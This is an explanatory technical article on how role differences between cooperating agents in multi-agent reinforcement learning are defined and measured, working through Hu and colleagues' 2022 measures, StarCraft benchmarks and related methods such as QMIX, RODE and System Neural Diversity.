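# Action-based, trajectory-based and contribution-based roles in multi-agent reinforcement learning

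## Teams of learning agents and the question of who does what

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment. In the cooperative version, they all receive the same reward, and after enough training they often do different jobs. In a simulated battle, for example, one unit may lead the enemy away while another shoots.

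An agent's part in its team is usually called its role, a term that is hard to define. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes three ways to measure how far the roles of two agents differ. The first compares the mix of actions each agent takes, the second where each agent goes and what it sees, and the third how much each agent adds to the team's value. The paper also claims that engineers can use these measures to decide how to train a team. Understanding the definitions and assessing that claim requires some technical background.

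### The cooperative task

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) describes roughly as follows. The environment has a true state $s$. At each time step every agent picks an action, and together these form a joint action $\mathbf{u}$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $\mathbf{u}$, and the whole team receives one shared reward $r(s,\mathbf{u})$, with no separate rewards for individual agents.

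No agent sees the true state either. Each receives a private observation, typically of whatever lies within a certain distance, and keeps a history of what it has observed and done. Its policy maps this history to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

Agents aim at future reward as well as the reward of the moment. The quantity to maximise is the return, $R_t = \sum_i \gamma^i r_{t+i}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given situation. For the team as a whole:

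$$Q(s_t,\mathbf{u}_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t,\mathbf{u}_t\right]$$

This team Q-value is hard to use directly. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and each further agent multiplies that number by ten. An agent that sees only its own surroundings also cannot evaluate a function that depends on the full state. The common solution is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use the true state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone.

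### Three choices in training

An engineer still has much to decide within that scheme. Hu and colleagues single out parameter sharing, communication and credit assignment, and pair each with one of their definitions of role.

Parameter sharing means training one network that all agents use. Every agent's experience then improves the same network, so learning needs less data. But agents in identical situations behave identically, because the network gives the same output for the same input. Most implementations reduce this problem by adding an identity number to each agent's input. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a team of robots that must learn to run a restaurant. The cooks should share what they learn about chopping, but cooks and waiters have almost nothing to share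 with each other.

Christianos and colleagues tested this in a task where each agent had to reach a landmark of its own colour without being able to see that colour. A shared network given identity numbers has enough information to solve the task, but its performance dropped sharply with only three colours, and enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours did not fix this. They attributed the failure to interference, in which updates that help one agent overwrite what another needs. In *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2023) report the same problem and address it by giving each type of agent its own region of a common network.

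Communication means that agents pass information to one another while they act. In the version that Hu and colleagues tested, each agent receives the average of its teammates' observations as well as its own observation. The extra information can help, but it also gives the network more inputs to interpret while the data still come from a policy that is close to random. The StarCraft benchmark's rules, set out by Samvelyan and colleagues, forbid agents to use one another's observations during testing, so scores with communication are not comparable with ordinary scores.

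Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of a team's shared reward each agent's actions deserve. The simplest approach is independent Q-learning, where every agent treats the team's reward as its own and ignores its teammates. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this may never converge, because each agent's environment keeps changing as its teammates learn.

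Value decomposition networks, or VDN, take a middle course. Each agent $a$ has its own Q-value $Q_a$, which depends only on what that agent has observed and done, and the team's Q-value is the sum:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_a Q_a$$

Training adjusts the sum to fit the team's reward, and the individual terms are learned as a by-product. Because the total is a sum, the best joint action is the one in which every agent takes its own best action, so there is no need to search through 100,000 combinations.

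QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues introduced, starts from the observation that a sum is stricter than necessary. It is enough that raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

In QMIX, a small neural network called the mixing network combines the agents' Q-values into the team's. Its weights are never negative, which guarantees the condition above. A second network sets those weights from the true state, so an agent's Q-value can affect the team's strongly in one state and weakly in another. VDN is the special case in which the derivative is always 1. Both methods rule out tasks where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

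More flexible methods do not always perform better. Samvelyan and colleagues compared the methods on fourteen StarCraft battles. With 27 marines against 30, QMIX won 49% of test games and VDN won none. With three ranged units against five melee fighters, VDN won 91% and QMIX 87%. In one large battle with 24 units a side, independent Q-learning won 99%, compared with 94% for VDN and 85% for QMIX. Such uneven results led Hu and colleagues to look for a property of the task that could be used to choose a method in advance.

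### The test tasks

Their main experiments use two families of tasks. The simpler is the Multi-agent Particle Environment (MPE), which Ryan Lowe and colleagues released in 2017. In it, discs move about, spread out over landmarks or chase one another. In the tasks that Hu and colleagues chose, every action is a move of some kind.

In MPE, discs move on a continuous plane, but researchers often loosely class it with grid worlds, where agents step from square to square. Hu (2024), in *Towards a Unified Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework*, a doctoral thesis that contains a revised version of the role work, lists it under "Grid World & Toy Task". Samvelyan and colleagues call it "grid-world like" in the same sentence that mentions its continuous control. Christianos and colleagues also use tasks with real grids, such as a warehouse where each robot sees only the three-by-three block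 of squares around it. The distinction has some bearing on measurement, because the overlap between what two agents see changes smoothly as they move on a plane but jumps a square at a time on a grid.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy, and healing units heal instead of attacking. Every agent sees to a distance of nine and can attack to a distance of six, whatever its unit type. The default reward counts damage dealt, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for victory, and the benchmark rescales the total so that a team can earn at most about 20 per battle. A score of 19.8 in Hu and colleagues' tables is therefore close to the maximum, and 6 is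 poor.

The name of a SMAC scenario lists the units in each army. In 4m_vs_3z, four marines fight three zealots, which are melee units. The letter s stands for stalker, h for hydralisk and c for colossus. Stalkers and hydralisks shoot from a distance. When the name gives only one army, as in 2s3z, both sides have that army.

The name 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z is harder to decode. The learning side has a stalker, a marine, a hydralisk and a unit labelled M, which Hu and colleagues do not spell out. In SMAC, M could be the marauder, a sturdy shooter, or the medivac, a flying healer. Usage elsewhere does not settle it, since *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) uses M for both, writing an army of seven marines, two marauders and one medivac as 7m2M1M. The ambiguity matters for the study of roles because a team with a healer is rather different from one without, and this army shows the widest differences between agents'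 Q-values in all of Hu and colleagues' data.

Only one of the ten SMAC battles for which they report role figures, 3s_vs_5z, is among the fourteen listed by Samvelyan and colleagues. Most of the others have four or fewer units on the learning side. Roles are easier to inspect in small teams, but results from small teams don't show how the measures behave in an army of 27.

A deeper weakness of SMAC is that its battles start the same way each time, so agents can often do well by memorising a sequence of actions. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed this by training agents that could see only their own identity number and the time step, and so could only replay a fixed script. On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, these agents did as well as agents with full observations. They failed to learn a good policy on only four of SMAC's maps.

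An apparent division of labour on a fixed map may be a set of memorised parts, one for each identity number. SMACv2 prevents this by drawing the unit types and starting positions at random for every battle, and it also gives units ranges close to their true ones in the game. The same agent may be a marine in one battle and a medivac in the next, so any role it plays has to come from what it observes. The scripted agents failed on every SMACv2 map that Ellis and colleagues tried. The benchmark remains in use, for instance in *MUTE* (2026). *HLSMAC* (2025) sets battles that call for strategy, such as threatening the enemy's base to draw its army away from one's own. Hu and colleagues measured roles in both MPE and StarCraft, and all their StarCraft measurements came from the older, fixed battles.

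### From two footballers to a number

Hu and colleagues introduced the three-way distinction in a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022. They explain it with two football players passing a ball back and forth. At any given instant one kicks while the other receives, so comparing single moments would give them different roles. Over half a minute their actions even out, and it seems natural to say that they play the same role. An action-based role therefore has to cover a stretch of time.

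However, the same two players may stand on opposite sides of the pitch, where they follow different paths and see different things. Comparing their actions misses these differences, so a trajectory-based role is needed. Other players, such as a forward and a goalkeeper, differ from the outset. Hu and colleagues found that kind of difference easy to notice but hard to define, so they measured it indirectly, by each agent's contribution to the team's value.

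Each definition yields a role distance $d_t^{\,i,j}$ between agents $i$ and $j$ at time $t$. Role diversity is the average of that distance over all pairs in a team of $N$ agents:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{N(N-1)/2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} d_t^{\,i,j}$$

The conference paper misprints the denominator as a summation sign with nothing after it, but Hu's thesis has the correct version. A team of four has six pairs, so the formula divides the sum of six distances by six.

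Averaging over pairs loses information. If three of four agents are identical and the fourth is at distance 1 from each of them, three of the six pairs differ and role diversity is 0.5. If the team instead consists of two identical pairs at distance 1 from each other, four of the six pairs differ and role diversity rises to 0.67. A single specialist also affects the average less as the team grows. One medivac at distance 1 from nine identical teammates gives a role diversity of only 0.2, even if the team depends entirely on it.

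The roles described so far are measured on a team that has already learned. Much of the literature instead uses "role" for a device inside the learning method. In RODE, a 2021 method by Tonghan Wang and colleagues, a role is a high-level choice that narrows down what an agent does next. Christianos and colleagues use roles to decide which agents share a network. Before training begins, their agents act at random, and a model learns to predict what each one will observe and what reward it will receive. Agents for which the model learns similar descriptions go into the same group, and each group trains one network.

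Keeping the two uses apart avoids circular reasoning. If a method sorts agents into roles, a later measurement of how different those roles are will partly reflect the sorting. Hu and colleagues avoid this by taking all their role measurements from one simple baseline, VDN with a separate network for each agent and no communication. However, separate networks start from different random weights, so they may diverge even when nothing in the task favors it. The measurement needs a trained team, but it may still come early enough to guide training. Hu's thesis reports that differences in role diversity can already show after about 100,000 steps, a twentieth of the two million in a standard run.

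## The view that a role is a pattern of actions

The main reason to identify a role from actions is that an agent controls very little else. Where it ends up also depends on obstacles, enemies and teammates, and the team's reward depends on everybody. Actions are also easier to compare than contributions, since all that is needed is a record of what each agent did or the probabilities in its policy. Comparing contributions requires estimating how much reward each agent brings in, and such estimates can be wrong. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of ways to measure how game-playing programs behave, adds that action distributions describe the decision itself, even when chance in the environment changes the outcome.

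The idea fits a StarCraft battle well. A unit that spends most of the fight shooting has a different job from one that spends it running, and a tally of their actions shows this difference. The difficulties are deciding how to count the actions and how to turn two tallies into one number.

### Averaging over a window

Hu and colleagues define the action-based role of agent $i$ at time $t$ as its average policy over a stretch of $2n+1$ steps:

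$$r_t^{\,i}=\frac{1}{2n+1}\sum_{m=-n}^{n}\pi_{t+m}^{\,i}$$

Here $\pi_t^{\,i}$ is the agent's policy at step $t$, a list of probabilities with one entry per action. The window runs $n$ steps back and $n$ steps forward, so the role at a given step can only be computed afterwards, from a recording. In SMAC tests, agents always take the action with the highest Q-value. Each $\pi_t^{\,i}$ is then 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, and the average is the share of steps the agent spent on each action.

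For the two footballers from the previous section, a window of one step gives the mixes (1, 0) and (0, 1), which do not overlap. Over five steps, one has kicked three times and received twice, and the other has done the reverse, so their mixes are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). These are close, and they get closer as the window grows.

The length of the window is less clear. Hu and colleagues describe $n$ as "half the length of the total time", which could mean a window as long as the whole battle. But their SMAC example uses only five steps, from $t-2$ to $t+2$. They also plot how role diversity rises and falls within a battle, and a full-length window would largely smooth out these changes. A short window is therefore more plausible.

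The length of the time window matters when agents trade jobs. Suppose one unit acts as a decoy for the first half of a battle and its teammate does so for the second half. A short window gives them very different roles throughout, but a window over the whole battle gives them the same role. A short window is therefore suited to checking whether agents divide the work at a given moment, and a long one to checking whether each has a lasting speciality.

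The mix of actions in a window of any length does not record their order. In 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers can beat five zealots only by kiting, which means making the enemy chase them while staying out of its reach. A stalker that alternates ten shots with ten steps back has the same mix of actions as one that shoots ten times and then steps back ten times, but the second would probably be killed before it finished.

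### Turning two mixes into a distance

To compare two mixes, Hu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,|\,q)=\sum_u p(u)\ln\frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result, so Hu and colleagues calculate it in both directions and add the two. This symmetrised version is the action-based role distance:

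$$d_t^{\,i,j}=\mathrm{KL}(r_t^{\,i}\,|\,r_t^{\,j})+\mathrm{KL}(r_t^{\,j}\,|\,r_t^{\,i})$$

For example, one agent's mix of attack and move is (0.9, 0.1) and another's is (0.1, 0.9). The divergence from the first mix to the second is $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\frac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76. The divergence in the other direction is the same because the mixes mirror each other, so the role distance, which is the sum of the two, is about 3.5.

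A third agent that divides its time equally between the two actions is about 0.88 from each of the others. The gap in probabilities has halved, from 0.8 to 0.4, but the distance has fallen to a quarter. Going from the first agent to the second by way of the third therefore adds up to 1.76, half the direct distance of 3.5. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, object to symmetrised KL because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and so is not a metric in the mathematical sense. In practice, a few very different pairs can dominate a team's average.

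A worse problem arises when one agent never takes an action that the other takes. The formula then divides by zero and the distance is infinite, even if the action is rare and the agents otherwise match. For example, an agent that goes north once in a hundred steps is infinitely far from one that never does. Such cases are routine in SMAC because, as Samvelyan and colleagues explain, a dead unit can take only the no-op action, which does nothing, and a living unit can never take it. Once the window lies entirely after a unit's death, that unit shares no action with any living teammate.

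Yet the values that Hu and colleagues report for StarCraft are all finite. With every action counted separately, they run from 9.1 in 4m_vs_5m to 32.5 in 3s_vs_4z. These are large numbers for this measure, as rewriting the distance shows:

$$d=\sum_u\big(p(u)-q(u)\big)\ln\frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

The absolute differences in probability add up to at most 2, so the distance is at most twice the largest log ratio. For a team to average 32.5, some pair of agents must have reached at least that value at some moment, and one of them must have been at least $e^{16.25}$, or about 11 million, times as likely as the other to take some action. (If the logarithms were in base 2, the figure would be about 78,000.) Action counts from a battle cannot produce such a ratio unless the battle lasts for millions of steps.

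Random exploration does not explain it either. In the standard SMAC set-up, agents in training end up choosing actions at random 5% of the time. With ten actions, each action would have a probability of at least 0.005, and two agents that never agreed on the best action would differ by about 10. Nine of the ten StarCraft values are higher.

The most likely explanation is a common programming fix that replaces zero with a tiny constant. Two agents with no action in common are about 37 apart with a constant of $10^{-8}$, and about 18 apart with $10^{-4}$. The reported values would then mostly reflect how often agents had no action in common, on a scale set by the constant. Alternatively, Hu and colleagues may have converted Q-values into smooth probabilities, in which case the scale would depend on how sharply the conversion favours the best action. The paper gives no rule for zeros, so the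 method remains uncertain. The values can rank tasks within the study, but a score of 24 does not mean twice the difference of a score of 12, and figures from another implementation may not be comparable.

A bounded distance, such as total variation, would avoid this. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it never exceeds 1. For the mixes (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.8. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) recommends it as one option for comparing policies with discrete actions.

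### Separate actions or kinds of action

For StarCraft, Hu and colleagues calculate action-based role diversity in two ways. Real action diversity counts every action separately, so moving north differs from moving south, and attacking one zealot differs from attacking another. Semantic action diversity first groups actions by kind, such as move and attack. In their MPE tasks every action is a move, so only real action diversity applies.

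| Battle | Separate | Grouped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4m_vs_5m | 9.1 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_3z | 13.2 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 18.7 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z | 15.8 | 2.7 | 13.1 |
| 2m | 12.2 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| 4m_vs_4z | 19.3 | 3.3 | 16.0 |
| 4m_vs_3z | 12.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 32.5 | 5.2 | 27.3 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 22.5 | 6.2 | 16.3 |
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 22.0 | 8.7 | 13.3 |

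The two counts give broadly similar rankings of the battles, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, but some pairs switch order. For example, 4m_vs_4z scores higher than 4m_vs_3z on separate actions (19.3 against 12.1) but lower on grouped actions (3.3 against 3.8).

The last column helps to explain why. KL divergence is the sum of a part that comes from how often agents choose each kind of action and a part that comes from their choices within each kind. If both counts use the same windows and the same treatment of zeros, subtracting the value for grouped actions from the value for separate actions gives the within-kind part. This is 16.0 for 4m_vs_4z and 8.3 for 4m_vs_3z. The marines in 4m_vs_4z differ more than those in 4m_vs_3z in where they walk and whom they shoot, but slightly less in how they divide their time between walking and shooting. The within-kind part is the larger one in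 all ten battles.

Whether direction and target belong to a role is debatable. One marine might spend half its time walking east and half shooting zealot 1, while another spends half its time walking west and half shooting zealot 2. The distance between them is infinite if each direction and target is counted separately, and zero if all moves are grouped together, and likewise all attacks. Zero seems about right if they are closing in on the same spot from opposite sides. But the choice of target is often central to teamwork in these battles. Good players concentrate fire on one enemy at a time and avoid overkill, which is dealing an enemy more damage than it takes to kill it. Grouping all attacks together discards information about targets. If healing were grouped with attacking too, a medivac and a shooter would have the same role, which would hide the most obvious speciality in the game.

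Hu and colleagues recommend a separate network for each agent when action-based role diversity is large, but they don't say how large it must be or which of the two counts to use. For a pair of battles like 4m_vs_4z and 4m_vs_3z, the choice of count determines which battle is the stronger candidate for separate networks.

### The three stages of 4m_vs_3z

Hu and colleagues follow action-based role diversity through three stages of one battle of four marines against three zealots. At first each marine looks for a good position, and diversity is high. Then the marines all fire at the same enemy, so their policies become similar and diversity falls. Finally the zealots break up the marines' formation, each marine has to deal with its own situation, and diversity rises again.

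The high value in the opening stage depends on counting each direction of movement as a separate action. Marines cannot shoot until an enemy is in range, so nearly all their first actions are moves. If all moves are grouped as one action, four marines walking in four directions count as doing the same thing.

Deaths may also contribute to the rise at the end. Marines tend to die late in a battle, and unless the calculation excludes dead units, each death adds pairs with no action in common. When one of four marines has died, three of the six pairs are of this kind, so the curve could rise without any change in the marines' behaviour.

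Hu and colleagues infer from this battle that separate networks suit the opening and closing stages and a shared network suits the middle. Ordinary training makes that choice once for the whole battle, so it applies a single average to three rather different situations.

### RODE and the effects of actions

The idea of tying roles to actions predates this measure. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used it in *RODE* to make learning easier. They reasoned that an agent doing one job needs only some of the available actions. For instance, a footballer without the ball only needs to explore how to move or sprint during an attack. If each role has a small set of actions, the agent has far fewer possibilities to try.

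RODE derives each role's set of actions from the actions' effects. A small network gives each action a vector, a short list of numbers. Another part of the model uses that vector, the agent's observation and its teammates' actions to predict the agent's next observation and the team's reward. Training therefore tends to give similar vectors to actions with similar effects. In StarCraft, about 50,000 samples are enough to learn the vectors, compared with two million steps for a whole training run. K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts the vectors into groups, and each role receives one group of actions. Actions that fit no group are added to all of them.

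From then on, a second learned component, the role selector, assigns every agent a role at regular intervals. Until the next assignment, the agent may choose only from that role's actions. An agent can therefore change roles during a battle, and several agents can have the same role at once. The project page for *RODE* gives examples from the corridor map, where six zealots face 24 zerglings. In one role, agents move to the edges to avoid being surrounded. In another, they alternate between attacking and retreating, which draws away part of the enemy force.

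The first version of the *RODE* paper reported the best results on 10 of SMAC's 14 maps, and the published version (Wang et al., 2021) lowered that number to 9. *R3DM* (2025) criticises existing methods for deriving roles only from an agent's past experience and argues that a role should also shape the agent's future behaviour.

Although RODE's roles are not measurements, its clusters are a compromise between Hu and colleagues' two ways of counting actions. Grouping actions by effect can put attacks on enemies of the same type together while keeping advances separate from retreats. However, RODE gives each action the same vector in every situation. This may be harmless in SMAC, where every battle on a map starts the same way. In SMACv2, starting positions vary, so moving east may be an advance in one battle and a retreat in the next.

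### Comparing policies on the same observations

Two agents can also act differently simply because they are in different places. System Neural Diversity, or SND, removes this source of difference. Bettini and colleagues first let the team act and record what every agent observes. They then feed each recorded observation to the policies of both agents $i$ and $j$, whichever agent it originally belonged to, and compare the outputs:

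$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|B|\,n}\sum_{t\in B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}W_2\big(\pi_i(o_k^t),\,\pi_j(o_k^t)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the set of recorded time steps, $n$ is the number of agents and $o_k^t$ is what agent $k$ observed at time $t$. SND is the average over all pairs, just as in role diversity:

$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j)$$

$W_2$, the Wasserstein distance, treats each distribution as a heap of probability and measures the least effort needed to move one heap into the shape of the other. Bettini and colleagues work with robots whose actions are continuous, such as a velocity, and whose policies output a bell curve. Suppose two robots have mean speeds of 0 and 1 and the same spread. Their Wasserstein distance is 1, whatever the spread. Their symmetrised KL divergence is 100 if the spread is 0.1 and 10,000 if it is 0.01, and it goes to infinity as the spread approaches zero. For policies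 with no randomness, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two outputs. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SND in this form to steer a team towards a chosen level of diversity.

Bettini and colleagues illustrate SND with four agents that start at random positions and must each reach an assigned goal. When all four had different goals, the behavioral distances between agents were between 1.38 and 1.49. When two of them shared a goal, the distance between those two fell to 0.15 and the others hardly changed. When all four shared one goal, every distance was 0.07 or 0.08. The reward was the same in every version, so it did not reflect these differences.

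The version with one goal shows how much SND and the action-based role distance can differ. An agent that starts west of the goal has to go east, and one that starts east of it has to go west. If they moved in discrete steps, Hu and colleagues' formula would put them very far apart, perhaps infinitely far, even though both follow the same rule and SND is close to zero.

Conversely, one agent might attack when healthy and retreat when hurt, while another does the reverse. If each is healthy half the time, both attack half the time, so their action-based role distance is zero. Their SND would be high, because they respond in opposite ways to every situation.

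Hu and colleagues' measure is more natural for describing who did what in a battle, since an agent's situation is part of its job, but SND is better for deciding whether agents need separate networks. A single shared network can already send agents in different places in different directions, so differences that come only from position don't justify separate networks. Bettini and colleagues also suggest using SND this way, since a shared policy is probably more efficient when SND is near zero. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction by defining policy distance separately from differences in what agents observe, in how the environment responds to them and in their objectives.

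Computing SND requires running each agent's network on its teammates' observations, so a log of actions is not enough, and all agents must share one observation format and one set of actions. Some of these observations may be unlike any in the network's training data, which makes its output hard to interpret. Bettini and colleagues reduce this risk by using only observations from actual runs of the team. In a fixed StarCraft battle, though, the network for a unit that always holds the left flank may never have been trained on observations from the right.

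SND and role diversity take the same average over pairs of agents, so Bettini and colleagues' findings about that average apply to both. When each agent had its own goal, SND stayed almost level as the team grew, at 1.51 for two agents and 1.43 for eight. When the team was divided equally between two goals, SND fell from 1.49 for two agents to 0.81 for eight. Bettini and colleagues consider this fall desirable because the added agents only duplicate existing behaviour. Hierarchic social entropy, an older measure from robotics that sorts agents into clusters, rose in both cases.

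### A cheaper version for large teams

Averaging over all pairs takes much more computation as teams grow. A team of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and a team of 500 has 124,750. Graph-SND averages the distances between only some pairs, which Ray represents as the links of a graph. The average can be weighted.

If the links are a random sample, the result estimates the full SND. Ray trained 100 agents on the goal task and compared the full measure with a sample of about a tenth of the pairs. The two curves overlapped throughout training, and the sample took about a tenth of the time. For 500 agents, one measurement took 1.6 seconds instead of 15.5. Ray also proves that, with 495 sampled pairs, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being off by no more than about 6% of the largest possible distance. A graph with the same number of links for every agent did even better in practice. For 500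 agents with nine links each, the result was within 0.13% of the full value.

The links can also follow the structure of the task, for example by joining only neighbours or agents that communicate. Graph-SND then measures local diversity and no longer estimates the full SND. If two squads behave differently from each other but the agents within each squad behave identically, Graph-SND is zero when every link lies inside a squad.

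Role diversity could use the same shortcut, but not with symmetrised KL as the distance, because symmetrised KL has no maximum and doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Ray's error limit for random samples holds only for a distance that has a maximum, and the corresponding guarantee for fixed graphs also needs the triangle inequality. Total variation meets both conditions and could be used instead.

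## The view that a role is a path and what is seen along it

A tally of actions leaves out where an agent is. Suppose two scouts start from the same point and walk along an east–west line, one unit per step. Out of every 20 steps, one scout takes 11 east and 9 west, and the other takes 9 east and 11 west. Their action mixes are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), so their action-based role distance is only 0.04. After 100 steps, they are 20 units apart. If each can see 9 units in either direction, the areas they see no longer overlap.

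Hu and colleagues base their second definition on how a slight difference in actions can build up over time into a real difference in behaviour. Even agents that take the same mix of actions can visit different places along the way. If one agent takes ten steps east and then ten north, and another takes the ten north first, they end at the same point but are about 14 step lengths apart halfway.

Location also matters because it affects the data agents learn from. Each agent sees only its surroundings, so agents that stay apart collect different data, even if they share a reward and choose similar actions. Their data overlap less when they can't see as far.

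It is debatable whether being in a different place gives an agent a different role. Two guards standing still at separate gates have the same action mix, and most people would say they have the same job, but if one joins the other, a gate is left unguarded. A path-based definition treats the two posts as different roles, which is useful when the team's success depends on covering an area.

### The area that two agents both see

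In principle, a trajectory-based role is the record of an agent's movements. Hu and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to compare two such records, so they instead measure how much of the map both agents can see. This observation overlap is easy to compute, always lies between 0 and 1, and accounts for how far the agents can see.

In SMAC, an agent's field of view is a circle of radius $r$ around it. If two agents are a distance $l$ apart, their circles share a lens-shaped area, which the straight line between the circles' crossing points cuts into two equal halves. Each half is a slice of one circle minus a triangle. The slice has an angle of $2\arccos(l/2r)$ and an area of $r^2\arccos(l/2r)$. The triangle has a height of $l/2$ and a base of $\sqrt{4r^2-l^2}$, so its area is $\frac{l}{4}\sqrt{4r^2-l^2}$. Doubling the difference gives the area of the lens:

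$$A=2r^2\arccos\!\left(\frac{l}{2r}\right)-\frac{l}{2}\sqrt{4r^2-l^2}$$

The overlap is this area as a share of one agent's field of view:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{A}{\pi r^2}\quad\text{if } l<2r,\qquad \text{overlap}=0\quad\text{if } l\ge 2r$$

When two marines with a sight radius of 9 are 6 apart, about 0.58 of the area each one sees is also seen by the other. Each circle of sight has an area of 254.5, and the lens where they overlap has an area of $199.4-50.9=148.5$, taking $\arccos(1/3)$ as about 1.231.

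Hu and colleagues' printed version contains three slips. It multiplies $(x_0-x_1)$ by $(x_1-x_0)$ in the distance formula, which puts a negative number under the square root unless the agents are in the same place. A later line has the digit 1 in place of the letter $l$. The formula also sets the overlap to zero when $l<2r$, which is exactly when the circles overlap. The wrong digit is the easiest to miss because, with the other two slips corrected, the formula would still give a believable answer of 0.76 for the marines' overlap.

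Hu and colleagues report average overlaps of 0.18 to 0.47 across eight StarCraft battles. The highest is in 4m_vs_5m, where both sides are marines. The mixed team of a stalker, a marine, a hydralisk and an M unit has an overlap of 0.41 against three zealots, 0.25 against four and 0.18 against five. For a single pair of units, 0.41 corresponds to a gap of about 9 and 0.18 to a gap of about 13. The team is the same in all three battles, so the overlap probably falls because more melee attackers force it to spread out.

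### High overlap means low diversity

Overlap measures similarity, but Hu and colleagues use it unchanged as the distance between two trajectory-based roles. Taken literally, their formula assigns the highest possible role diversity to a team whose members all stand on one spot. In their discussion, however, they use the opposite scale, describing trajectory-based diversity as large in 3s_vs_5z, where overlap is 0.21, and small in 4m_vs_5m, where it is 0.47.

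The same confusion affects their advice on communication. They write in the introduction that agents don't need to communicate when trajectory-based diversity is below 30 percent, but in their closing guideline they recommend avoiding communication when that diversity is large. The two statements agree only if the 30 percent refers to overlap.

Defining the role distance as one minus the overlap solves the problem. An overlap below 30 percent then means a trajectory-based role diversity above 0.7. The diversity is 0.79 in 3s_vs_5z and 0.53 in 4m_vs_5m.

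### A snapshot that depends on eyesight

Despite its name, the trajectory-based distance uses only the agents' positions at one time step. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with paths over five steps, but their formula contains no sum over time. For example, two guards who walk the same circular route, 10 units in radius, and stay on opposite sides are always 20 units apart. With a sight radius of 9, their overlap is always zero, even though after one lap they have covered the same path and seen the same ground.

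Averaging the overlap over a whole battle would not help here, since the average is also zero. It measures how much two agents' views overlap at the same moment, so it cannot show whether they follow similar routes at different times.

The result also depends on how far the agents can see. The table shows the overlap for the three sight radii that Hu and colleagues use in later experiments. The shortest radius equals the attack range, and a radius of 9 is the normal setting in SMAC.

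| Distance between agents | Radius 6 | Radius 9 | Radius 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Two marines 6 apart can therefore have a trajectory-based distance of 0.61, 0.42 or 0.21, depending on the sight radius. This dependence makes sense for deciding about communication, because a teammate has more to report when the listener can see less. It is harder to justify when the distance is meant to describe the agents' jobs, and it means that a fixed threshold such as 30 percent cannot safely be reused in a task with a different sight radius.

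The formula also assumes that all agents see equally far. If one agent has a radius of 6 and a nearby teammate has a radius of 18, the teammate may see everything the first agent does, while the first sees a ninth of the teammate's view. The overlap would then be 1 or 0.11, depending on whose view is in the denominator. The formula doesn't account for dead units either. If the calculation keeps a dead unit's last position, the overlap falls as its teammates move away, whatever they are doing.

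Finally, a shared view of empty ground counts as much as a shared view of the enemy. Hu and colleagues suggest a different version of the overlap measure for agents that navigate buildings using camera images. Software first lists the objects in each agent's images, and the overlap is the number of objects both agents have seen divided by the number either has seen. If one agent has seen a sofa, a lamp and a table, and another has seen a lamp, a table, a bed and a sink, they share two objects out of five, or 0.4. The list can cover an agent's whole path, so this version can compare histories. Hu and colleagues also consider comparing the images directly through a pretrained vision network, but expect the result to be noisy.

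### Rewarding agents for being recognisable

Other researchers have used paths to create differences between agents during training. Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, train a classifier to predict which agent made a given observation. Each agent's reward is

$$r+\alpha\,p(i\,|\,o_i)$$

where $r$ is the team's reward, $p(i\,|\,o_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct agent, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Agents earn more by going where their teammates don't go. This makes them easier to tell apart, which strengthens the bonus further.

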